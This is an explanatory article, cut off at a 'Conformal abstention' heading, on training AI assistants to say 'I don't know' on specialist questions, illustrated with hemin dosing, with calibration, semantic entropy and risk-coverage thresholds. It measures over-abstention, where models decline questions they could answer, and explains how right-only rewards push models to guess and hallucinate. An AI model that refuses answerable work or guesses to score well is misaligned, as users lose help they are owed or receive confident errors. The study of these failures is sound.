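# Training AI assistants to decline specialist questions beyond their reliable knowledge

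## What it means for an assistant to decline for lack of knowledge

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to generate text of their own. People ask them about medicine, law, engineering and other fields in which most askers could not spot a wrong answer. The models answer many of these questions well, but they also produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. An assistant can avoid some of these errors by declining to answer when its answer would probably be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Abstention is difficult to train because a model that declines too often is of little use, and because the people or programs that grade its answers may also be unable to tell which are right.

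A hospital doctor might ask an assistant how much hemin to give a patient having an attack of acute hepatic porphyria. The acute hepatic porphyrias are inherited disorders in the production of heme, the iron-bearing part of haemoglobin. They cause symptoms in roughly one person in 100,000, and intravenous hemin is the standard treatment for attacks. *AGA Clinical Practice Update on Diagnosis and Management of Acute Hepatic Porphyrias* (Wang, Bonkovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual dose as 3–4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight once a day, typically for four days. The American Porphyria Foundation's *Panhematin Administration Video & Guide* allows 1–4 milligrams per kilogram a day for 3 to 14 days, but also gives 3–4 as standard practice.

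The assistant might state that dose. It might say just as confidently that the dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram a day, though *Hemin Dosage*, a Drugs.com reference page, lists a maximum of 6 in 24 hours. It might say that the dose is probably around 3 milligrams but that the doctor should check with a pharmacist. It might say that it does not know. Or it might say that it does not give doses for prescription drugs, because a mistake could injure a patient.

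From here on, only "I don't know" counts as abstention. The reply with "probably" in it is hedging, because it still gives a dose the doctor can act on. The reply about injury is a safety refusal. One way to tell a safety refusal from an abstention is that the model would still refuse if it had the correct dose, whereas a model that abstained would then answer.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model that is unsure of a dose, for example, cannot tell whether a hedged answer would be right, and so better than declining, or wrong, and so worse. The ranking does not cover safety refusals, which do not depend on whether the answer is right.

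Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety can read almost alike. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four matched requests to test whether they are also similar inside a model. One template asks for somebody's phone number. If the person is invented, the model should decline because there is nothing to know, and if the person is real and private, it should decline to protect them. The other two requests in each set call for a normal answer. Across six models, the researchers found that the internal activity behind both kinds of refusal had a large shared component. The differences were mainly in the later layers of the network. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from this activity also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge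 refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Training that targets one kind of refusal may well affect the other. When Son and colleagues trained models on safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second, the models lost general ability and answered fewer knowledge questions correctly. The reverse order largely avoided these losses.

### Three reasons to abstain

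The hemin dose is in the medical literature, so a model that cannot supply it has a gap in its knowledge. Other questions about porphyria have no known answer. Wang and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether the chronic symptoms some patients have between attacks come from a persistently raised level of a heme precursor or from nerve damage that never fully healed. A third group of questions rests on a false assumption or omits necessary information. Someone who asks for the best dose of valproic acid, an anticonvulsant, to stop seizures during a porphyria attack assumes that the drug is suitable, but doctors must avoid it in this disease. Someone who asks how many milligrams of hemin to draw up, without giving the patient's weight, has left out information needed to work out the dose.

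The rest of this discussion concerns gaps in the model's own knowledge. Unlike the other two reasons for declining, this one depends on the model, which matters a good deal for training. Nobody can answer the question about chronic symptoms, so every model should reply "nobody knows," and a researcher can label the question once. For the hemin question, a large model may know the dose and should then give it, while a smaller one should decline, and the label may have to change when either model is trained further. The user also needs something different. When a question is incomplete, the model should ask for the missing detail, but when the model lacks the knowledge, the doctor needs a better source.

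Test sets do not always separate the reasons for abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of existing datasets, sorts its questions into six situations that call for abstention: no agreed answer exists, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of personal viewpoint, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intention is unclear. None of these covers a settled fact that the model never learned, though the possibly outdated answer comes closest. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) has a category for missing knowledge but fills it with questions about invented things. The model should answer when asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and abstain when asked who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. No model can have learned the author of an invented novel, but the question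 also has a false premise, so good behaviour on it is weak evidence of how a model will handle a question about the dose of a real drug. Models can also fail to abstain on invented things. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), the model under test chose "I don't know" for only 10 of 100 questions about a fictional organ.

### Partial and full abstention

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention more broadly, as refusing to answer a query for any reason, and treats it as a spectrum. In full abstention, the model says "I don't know" or something equivalent. In partial abstention, it might say that it cannot answer and then suggest what the answer might be. The survey adopts five types of wording from earlier work: the model says that it cannot help, disputes the question, sets out several views without choosing one, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or declines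 for lack of knowledge or certainty. This definition includes both hedging and safety refusals, so figures for "abstention" in different papers may not describe the same behaviour.

The survey's framework bases the decision on three scores between 0 and 1. For a question x and a draft answer y, a(x) is the degree to which the question can be answered, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in the draft, and h(x, y) is how well the question and draft agree with human values such as safety and privacy. A refusal function r(x, y) combines the scores. It equals 1 (full abstention) if any score is 0, and 0 (a full answer) if all three are 1. For all other scores, the system's designer chooses the rule, such as a weighted average or a set of cut-offs.

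One rule that satisfies the definition is r = 1 − min(a, c, h), so the lowest score determines r. Suppose the hemin question is perfectly answerable and harmless, so a = h = 1, and the model's confidence in its draft is c = 0.4. Then r = 0.6, and a designer who wants a yes-or-no decision must still choose whether 0.6 is high enough to withhold the draft. Abstention for lack of knowledge is the case in which c alone determines r. How well it works depends on how closely c matches the actual chance that the draft is correct, a property called calibration.

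### How training shapes the decision

A model acquires its knowledge and its habits of answering in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, lists these stages in order: pretraining, midtraining (a second round of pretraining), training to handle longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The model gets nearly all its information about porphyria this way, along with a tendency to complete sentences. A text that begins "the usual dose of hemin is" continues with a number, and a model trained on few pages about the disease can learn that a number belongs there without learning which one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language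 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that next-word prediction creates a statistical pressure towards hallucination in this way. Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention during pretraining, and the methods in their survey are all applied later.

Supervised fine-tuning turns this text predictor into something that answers questions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the model as training on pairs of prompts and responses, still by predicting the next word, and so learning to produce similar responses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples for this stage, then 150,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response for preference tuning. A developer can teach abstention during fine-tuning by making "I don't know" the response to some questions, but choosing those questions is difficult. The model learns to imitate whatever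 response the developer supplies, even when that response gives a dose the model had no knowledge of or declines to give one it had.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer instead of copying one and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model should learn always to guess. Kalai and colleagues criticise tests that count only correct answers for the same reason. With a penalty for wrong answers, answering earns more on average than abstaining only if the probability of being right is high enough. The size of the penalty sets this minimum probability, called the answer threshold.

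During training, a grader determines the reward for each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences between responses. In the variant with verifiable rewards, it is a fixed program that checks the response against rules, as *OLMo-Detect* explains. Tests also need a grader. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult questions in six professional and academic domains, uses a language model to compare replies with reference answers and sort them into four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, the grader should mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain as "not attempted".

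Grading an answer is fairly easy with the reference answer. Without it, a grader has to judge whether 3 or 10 milligrams of hemin sounds right, and most people would have no idea. Abstentions are even harder to grade, because even the reference answer does not show whether the model would have been right if it had tried.

### Measures and a worked example

Suppose two models, A and B, take the same test of 100 specialist questions, all of which have a known answer. Model A answers every question and gets 48 right and 52 wrong. Model B declines 40 questions and answers the other 60, getting 42 right and 18 wrong. When the experimenters then make B answer the 40 questions it declined, it gets 6 right and 34 wrong, which brings its total to 48 right, the same as A's. The two models have the same amount of knowledge and differ only in that B declines some questions when it is allowed to.

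| Measure | Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | **48%** | 42% |
| Coverage | attempted ÷ all questions | **100%** | 60% |
| Selective accuracy | correct ÷ attempted | 48% | **70%** |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all not answered correctly | 52/52 = 100% | **18/58 = 31%** |
| Net score | % correct − % wrong | −4 | **+24** |
| Over-abstention | declined but would have been right ÷ all it would get right | **0%** | 6/48 = 12.5% |

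Model A does better on accuracy, coverage and over-abstention, and Model B does better on the other measures. Model B's net score is 28 points higher, which is the 34 errors it avoided minus the 6 correct answers it withheld.

Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails. A model that answered all 100 questions and got 95 right would have a rate of 100%, because it got the other 5 wrong, while Model B, with 18 errors, has a rate of 31%. Oddly, a model that declines every question gets a net score of 0, which is higher than Model A's. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and note that such a model would have come fourth among the 36 they tested in 2025.

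Net score also gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. If a right answer instead adds 1 point and a wrong answer subtracts k points, Model A scores 48 − 52k and Model B scores 42 − 18k, so B leads when k exceeds 6/34, or about 0.18. Almost anyone would set k higher than that for a question about a drug dose, where an error can do far more harm than a correct answer does good. In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, k is 0 and Model A wins.

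Over-abstention can be measured in at least two ways, which give very different figures. The table counts a refusal as excessive only if Model B would have been right, which gives 12.5%. Wen and colleagues calculate the rate over all questions that human annotators labelled as not calling for abstention. Every question in the example has a known answer, so all 40 refusals would count as excessive, for a rate of 40%. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) labels by question in a similar way. It uses 2,900 multiple-choice questions, 900 of them on the theory of South Indian Carnatic music, and counts "I don't know / none of the above" as right only for the half that lack the correct option. When the correct option is listed, a model that admits it has never learned a particular raga loses the mark, although its guess might well have been wrong. The table's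 measure is better for gaps in a model's own knowledge, but computing it requires making the model answer the questions it declined.

The names of the measures vary as well. Wen and colleagues list selective accuracy as "reliable accuracy" and net score as "effective reliability". *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts correct abstentions towards accuracy. If a refusal counts as correct whenever the model would otherwise have been wrong, Model B's accuracy under that definition is 42 + 34 = 76%, against 48% for Model A, which reverses the ranking in the first row of the table.

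## What a model reliably knows and whether it can tell

When the experimenters in the last example made Model B answer the 40 questions it had declined, it got 6 right, but some of those may have been luck. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. A better test is to ask the question many times, in several wordings, and measure the share of answers that are right. If that share is high, the model reliably knows the answer. How high it needs to be depends on the use. A doctor will want more certainty about a dose than a student will about a quiz question.

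Most experiments use a simpler version of this test. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) measured how often a model's repeated answers to a single wording were correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) counted a fact as known only if the model got it right in all six attempts, five with some randomness and one without. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) classified subjects instead of questions. A subject, such as a film or a basketball player, was "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got them all wrong.

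### Hard cases for the definition

Asking a question repeatedly exposes most lucky guesses. A model that picks a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right once, and about a 1 in 133,000 chance of being right twice. Guesses are harder to detect on yes-or-no questions, because a model that always answers "yes" will be right whenever "yes" is correct, even if it knows nothing about the subject. Asking both whether a drug is safe in porphyria and whether doctors should avoid it for these patients reveals this kind of guess, since the model will answer "yes" to both.

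A model may also know a general rule without its exception. However the question is worded, it might correctly say that valproic acid prevents seizures, and then just as consistently recommend the drug for a seizure during a porphyria attack, when doctors must avoid it. Evaluators therefore have to assess reliable knowledge question by question, because good answers about anticonvulsants in general are weak evidence that the model knows the exception.

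Suppose a new guideline changes the hemin dose after a model's training ends, and the model keeps giving the old dose every time. The model reliably knew the dose before the revision and no longer does, but nothing inside it has changed, so no measurement of the model alone could detect the difference.

The same is true of common misconceptions. A model that has learned the myth that people use only 10% of their brains may repeat it in every sample, however the question is worded. This isn't reliable knowledge, because the answer is wrong, but someone who doesn't know the right answer sees only that the model is consistent.

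### Why specialist facts are the weak spot

Far more web pages name the capital of France than give the dose of hemin. The dose is also hard to work out from anything else. A model that has learned grammar can write a correct sentence it has never seen, but no rule gives a drug's dose from its name.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that pretraining produces errors on arbitrary facts, which no pattern helps predict, even when the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of candidates and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Birthdays fit well, with 364 wrong candidates for each person. The theorem also assumes that the training text is free of errors,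 states each fact in only one way, and covers the same mix of questions that the model will later face.

Let s be the share of training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once in the data (the singleton rate), N the number of training examples, and m the smallest number of wrong candidates for any question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

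The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is zero if the responses to which the model gives more than a certain small probability make up the same share of its output as of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. With 100 million statements and δ = 0, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, so the pretrained model will get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues omit the small terms and give the figure as 20%.

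Facts that appear only once in the training data are linked to errors, even if the model memorises them, because their number can be used to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 birthday statements, 200 of them about people who appear only once. If one statement is hidden at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't mention the same person. A new question from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone who is missing from the data. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, and the method of estimating it from single occurrences goes back to Alan Turing. The model can only guess a missing person's birthday or decline to answer, and if the training text usually gives a date, it will usually guess.

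Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often records repeated. As the share of records seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This slope of about one half is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40%.

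The theorem leaves several kinds of error unexplained:

- Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so s is close to zero and the bound permits a model to make no errors. Models do in fact rarely get capitals wrong.
- Academic references also tend to appear several times, in CVs, indexes and other papers, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause.
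- Counting letters follows a rule, but models read text in chunks called tokens, which hide the spelling. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time.
- False statements in the training text can be learned like true ones.

The hemin dose probably belongs with the academic references, because guidelines, patient organisations and drug databases all publish it. A large model that gets it wrong was probably trained on it but failed to retain it. The theorem applies better to details that appear in only one case report. It also covers only pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Such a program would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary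 text, but an assistant doesn't need that kind of calibration.

### Calibration

The theorem's form of calibration compares a model's output with its training text. For abstention, it is more useful to compare the model's confidence in its answers with how often they are right. Suppose two models, C and D, each answer 300 questions, 100 at each of three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Model C: right | Model D: right |
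|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 30 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated, and Model D is overconfident by 20 points at every confidence level. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error, is 0 for C and 0.20 for D.

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 70%, and gets 70% of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to withhold. For that, right answers also need to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Model C has an AUROC of 0.71 and Model D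 0.68, so D ranks its answers almost as well as C does. A developer who discovered D's 20-point gap could subtract it from D's stated confidence.

### Token probability

The signal that takes the least compute is the probability the model gave to the words it produced. Some researchers use the probability of the answer's first token, and others use the gap between the two most probable tokens. If a model stating a hemin dose gives "3" a probability of 0.6 and "10" a probability of 0.3, the first-token probability is 0.6 and the gap is 0.3.

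Kadavath and colleagues studied Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The largest were well calibrated across a wide range of multiple-choice tests, as long as they saw the lettered options first. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. This is a bad sign for abstention, since that option is the closest thing to declining on such a test.

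On open questions, a model spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" can both be right, so each may get a low probability even when their combined probability is high. Later training can also make the probabilities less well calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI charts that Kalai and Vempala reproduce. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar loss in models trained on human feedback, though a single adjustment to how sharply the probabilities were peaked corrected much of it.

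### The model's own estimate

A second approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In the method that Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), the model writes an answer, then rereads it with the question and judges it. The probability the model gives to "True" is its estimate that the answer is correct. These estimates improved with model size, and when the model could see several of its other attempts before judging an answer. They were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but less so without them.

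The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before writing one. They added a small output layer to the network and trained it on whether the model's sampled answers were right. A question that the model gets right in 7 of 10 samples should receive about 0.7. After training on trivia alone, the predictor could partly distinguish the arithmetic, programming and story-completion problems that the model would solve from those it would not, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. A developer who trained such a predictor on general knowledge could not safely assume that the model would correctly answer 70% of the porphyria questions scored at 0.7.

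P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for models in general rather than what this particular model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) reflected some self-knowledge, but the advantage was small. A predictor that mostly recognises hard questions would make a model with unusually good medical training decline hard medical questions it could answer.

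### Agreement between samples

A model that knows an answer should give the same answer each time it is asked. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The inconsistency suggests that the model didn't know the date, though any one of these answers might have looked like knowledge on its own.

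Free-text answers are harder to compare, because two sentences can differ in every word and mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups answers by meaning. The method draws ten answers to a question and uses a language model to check, for each pair, whether each answer implies the other. If so, the two go into the same group. The method then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group. In the simpler version, p is the group's share of the ten answers. If all ten answers to the hemin question give the same dose, the semantic entropy is 0. If eight give 3–4 milligrams and two give 10, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

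In one medical example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D. Few readers would notice the wrong letter in a single answer, but repeated answers fall into two groups, one for each variant.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy based on exact wording, without the grouping. A classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity averaged 0.687, and did worse when the questions differed from those it had trained on. Semantic entropy needs no training on labelled errors, which is an advantage in specialist fields, where labels are expensive. However, the grouping can fail, as it did on a question about when a British satellite television service launched. It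 put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so the answer was wrongly marked as uncertain.

Those experiments used models from 2023. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler agreement check on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The published scores imply roughly these rates of agreement:

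| Model | Agreed when the first answer was right | Agreed when the first answer was wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 32% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 32% | 0.77 |
| Grok 4 | 73% | 32% | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 67% | 0.63 |

For three of the models, comparing two attempts works nearly as well as comparing ten did for the older models, though the questions are different. Agreement is much less informative for Claude Opus 4.5, which repeated two-thirds of its wrong answers. This is likely because Opus 4.5 had already declined about a third of the questions without any check, while none of the others declined more than about 7%. The errors it still made were probably ones it was more likely to repeat.

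The same experiment directly tests whether these models can act on their confidence. When the instructions gave 75% of the credit for abstaining, a model should have answered only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. All four models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, and they answered too often for this threshold.

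### Internal features for familiar names

Some of the signals may exist before the model writes anything. Ferrando and colleagues looked for them in the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. Some features were active almost only for names familiar to the model, and others almost only for unfamiliar names. One feature for unfamiliar names responded to "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", but not to "Michael Jordan" or *12 Angry Men*.

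The researchers then tested whether these features affect behaviour by changing their strength. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar subjects, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The features came from Gemma before its chat training, yet they controlled refusals in the chat version. Fine-tuning may therefore teach a model to abstain partly by linking refusal to existing features that distinguish known names from unknown ones.

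Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related mechanism. Features that promote "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the answer isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous one that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Most of these interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, so the features are probably only part of the explanation.

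This failure is especially worrying for specialist questions. A model may have read enough about porphyria and hemin for both names to be familiar without having retained the dose. Ferrando and colleagues did find a different feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. It predicted errors in a small Gemma chat model with an AUROC of 0.73, which is better than chance but well short of a dependable test.

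A model's behaviour also does not always reflect the information it encodes. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct encodes whether a question is answerable separately from its tendency to abstain. If the model also encodes gaps in its own knowledge separately from that tendency, training could improve abstention by linking the two more closely, without adding knowledge.

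### Confident errors

All these signals rely on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. Simhi and colleagues showed that many errors come without uncertainty, even when the model has the right answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again after a short introduction. In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. The other describes two students preparing for a test, and includes deliberate spelling mistakes and the advice that guessing is better than leaving a blank. The models now got some of the questions wrong.

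The researchers measured confidence in these answers by first-token probability, the gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but 10 to 40% of the errors still fell on the confident side of it. Errors were more confident after chat training. About a fifth of errors had a first-token probability above 0.5 in the base version of the Mistral model, and about a fifth were above 0.9 in the chat version. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 9 billion.

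On trivia questions, 27% of the confident errors Llama made under either introduction occurred under both. Random selections of the same number of errors would have overlapped by about 4%, so these errors were not just noise.

Still, the same figures mean that the models were uncertain when they made 60 to 90% of the errors, so a system could have caught those. The facts in question also fail the earlier definition of reliable knowledge, because a change of context turned right answers into wrong ones. Resampling a single prompt can miss this, but comparing answers with and without the introduction would show it. A developer who relies on agreement between answers should therefore vary the wording as well as resample. The test used open models with at most 27 billion parameters and introductions designed to cause mistakes, so its percentages may not apply to larger assistants in ordinary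 use.

Varying the wording of a question does not reveal an error that the model makes every time. Simhi and colleagues left out cases in which the model never had the right answer, and Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy cannot catch mistakes learned consistently from the training data. A model that has learned an outdated hemin dose may give it a high probability, rate it as true, repeat it however the question is worded and recognise the drug's name. To find that error, somebody has to compare the answer with a source outside the model.

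## Selective prediction: answering only above a confidence threshold

If each draft answer has a confidence score, a developer can use selective prediction without changing the model. The system shows the answer if its score is above a threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know". The developer can set the threshold based on how serious an error would be or on the highest error rate that users will accept.

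### Deriving the threshold from the cost of an error

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −L. If the answer has a probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L), so L/(1 + L) is the answer threshold.

| L (cost of an error) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
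|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A student revising for an exam can check an answer against a textbook, so an error may do about as much harm as a right answer does good, and L is around 1. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. For a doctor asking about the hemin dose, L may be above 9, but even at 9 an answer with the same 60% chance is worth 0.6 − 3.6 = −3 on average. The assistant should therefore answer the student and decline to answer the doctor, although it is equally sure of both answers.

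Abstaining can be worth more or less than 0. If it is worth a, the threshold becomes (L + a)/(1 + L). A doctor who can easily ask a pharmacist loses little when the assistant declines and may get a reliable dose from the pharmacist, so a might be 0.5, which raises the threshold at L = 9 from 90% to 95%. If the doctor has no other source, a might be −0.5, which lowers the threshold to 85%.

C. K. Chow studied this rule in 1957 for machines that recognise characters, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave a general relation between the error and rejection rates. In his version, an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of t, and the machine rejects a character when its most probable reading has a probability below 1 − t. No other rule rejects fewer characters at the same error rate. Setting t = 1/(1 + L) gives the threshold above.

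That result requires the true probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, note that Chow's papers deal with cases where these are fully known. A language model supplies only an estimate. Model D from the calibration example was right 70% of the time when its confidence was 90%. With L = 3, D would give those answers under the rule, because 90% is above the 75% threshold. But each is worth 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 on average, so D would do better to decline. A developer can avoid this mistake by measuring how often answers above each score are wrong, instead of treating the scores as probabilities.

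### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and the developer grades the answers and ranks them by confidence. Each row of the table shows the result of answering every question down to that rank and declining the rest.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of all ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
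| 2 | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.91 | right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.85 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.80 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.72 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.60 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.50 | right | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.35 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the fifth column against the fourth. Risk is the error rate among the answers given, or 1 minus selective accuracy. A perfect ranking would put the six right answers first, so the curve would stay at 0% up to 60% coverage. A random ranking would give about 40% throughout. Risk at full coverage is 40% under any ranking, because the model gets four of the ten questions wrong.

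The curve lets a developer compare confidence scores for the same model. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) compared two scores for a network that labels photographs. The first was the network's highest output probability, and the second was based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

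Ideally, a threshold would eliminate errors altogether. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied when this is possible, assuming that some rule in a known set classifies every case correctly. Their learner answers only when all the rules that fit the training data agree, so it never makes an error. If the set of rules is finite, the share of cases it declines shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. For linear classifiers, though, they found a distribution of cases on which any learner that guarantees zero errors has to decline everything. Practical methods therefore aim for a small error rate instead.

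### Setting a threshold from held-out data

Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that people often cannot put sensible numbers on the costs in Chow's rule, and give the example of a car's autopilot deciding when to hand control back to the driver. In their method, the user chooses a maximum error rate among the answers given, and a small probability δ that the method may fail to keep to it. The procedure then has four steps:

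1. Collect labelled examples that the model did not train on, and rank the model's answers to them by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle of the ranking, and count the errors above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold so that the model answers more. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat from step 2, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

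The bound in step 3 allows for luck. If k of the n answers above the threshold are wrong, the bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability only δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ.

With δ = 5%, 100 answers with no errors give an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, and 100 answers with 5 errors give about 10%. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the method divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries.

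Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of them. They used about 5,000 images to set a threshold that would keep the error rate at or below 1% with 99.9% confidence. On about 5,000 other images, the network answered for 79% and got 0.9% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, a network answered for almost 60% of the images, and they could guarantee with the same confidence that the right label would be among its top five guesses for 98% of those.

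Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) that the search in step 4 can fail because it assumes that answering more questions always raises the error rate among the answers given. In the ten-answer table, that rate falls from 25% at rank 4 to 17% at rank 6, so a search with a 20% target that tried rank 4 first would turn back and never find rank 6. The method reports the bound it reached, so the developer can at least see when it has missed the target.

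### Conformal abstention

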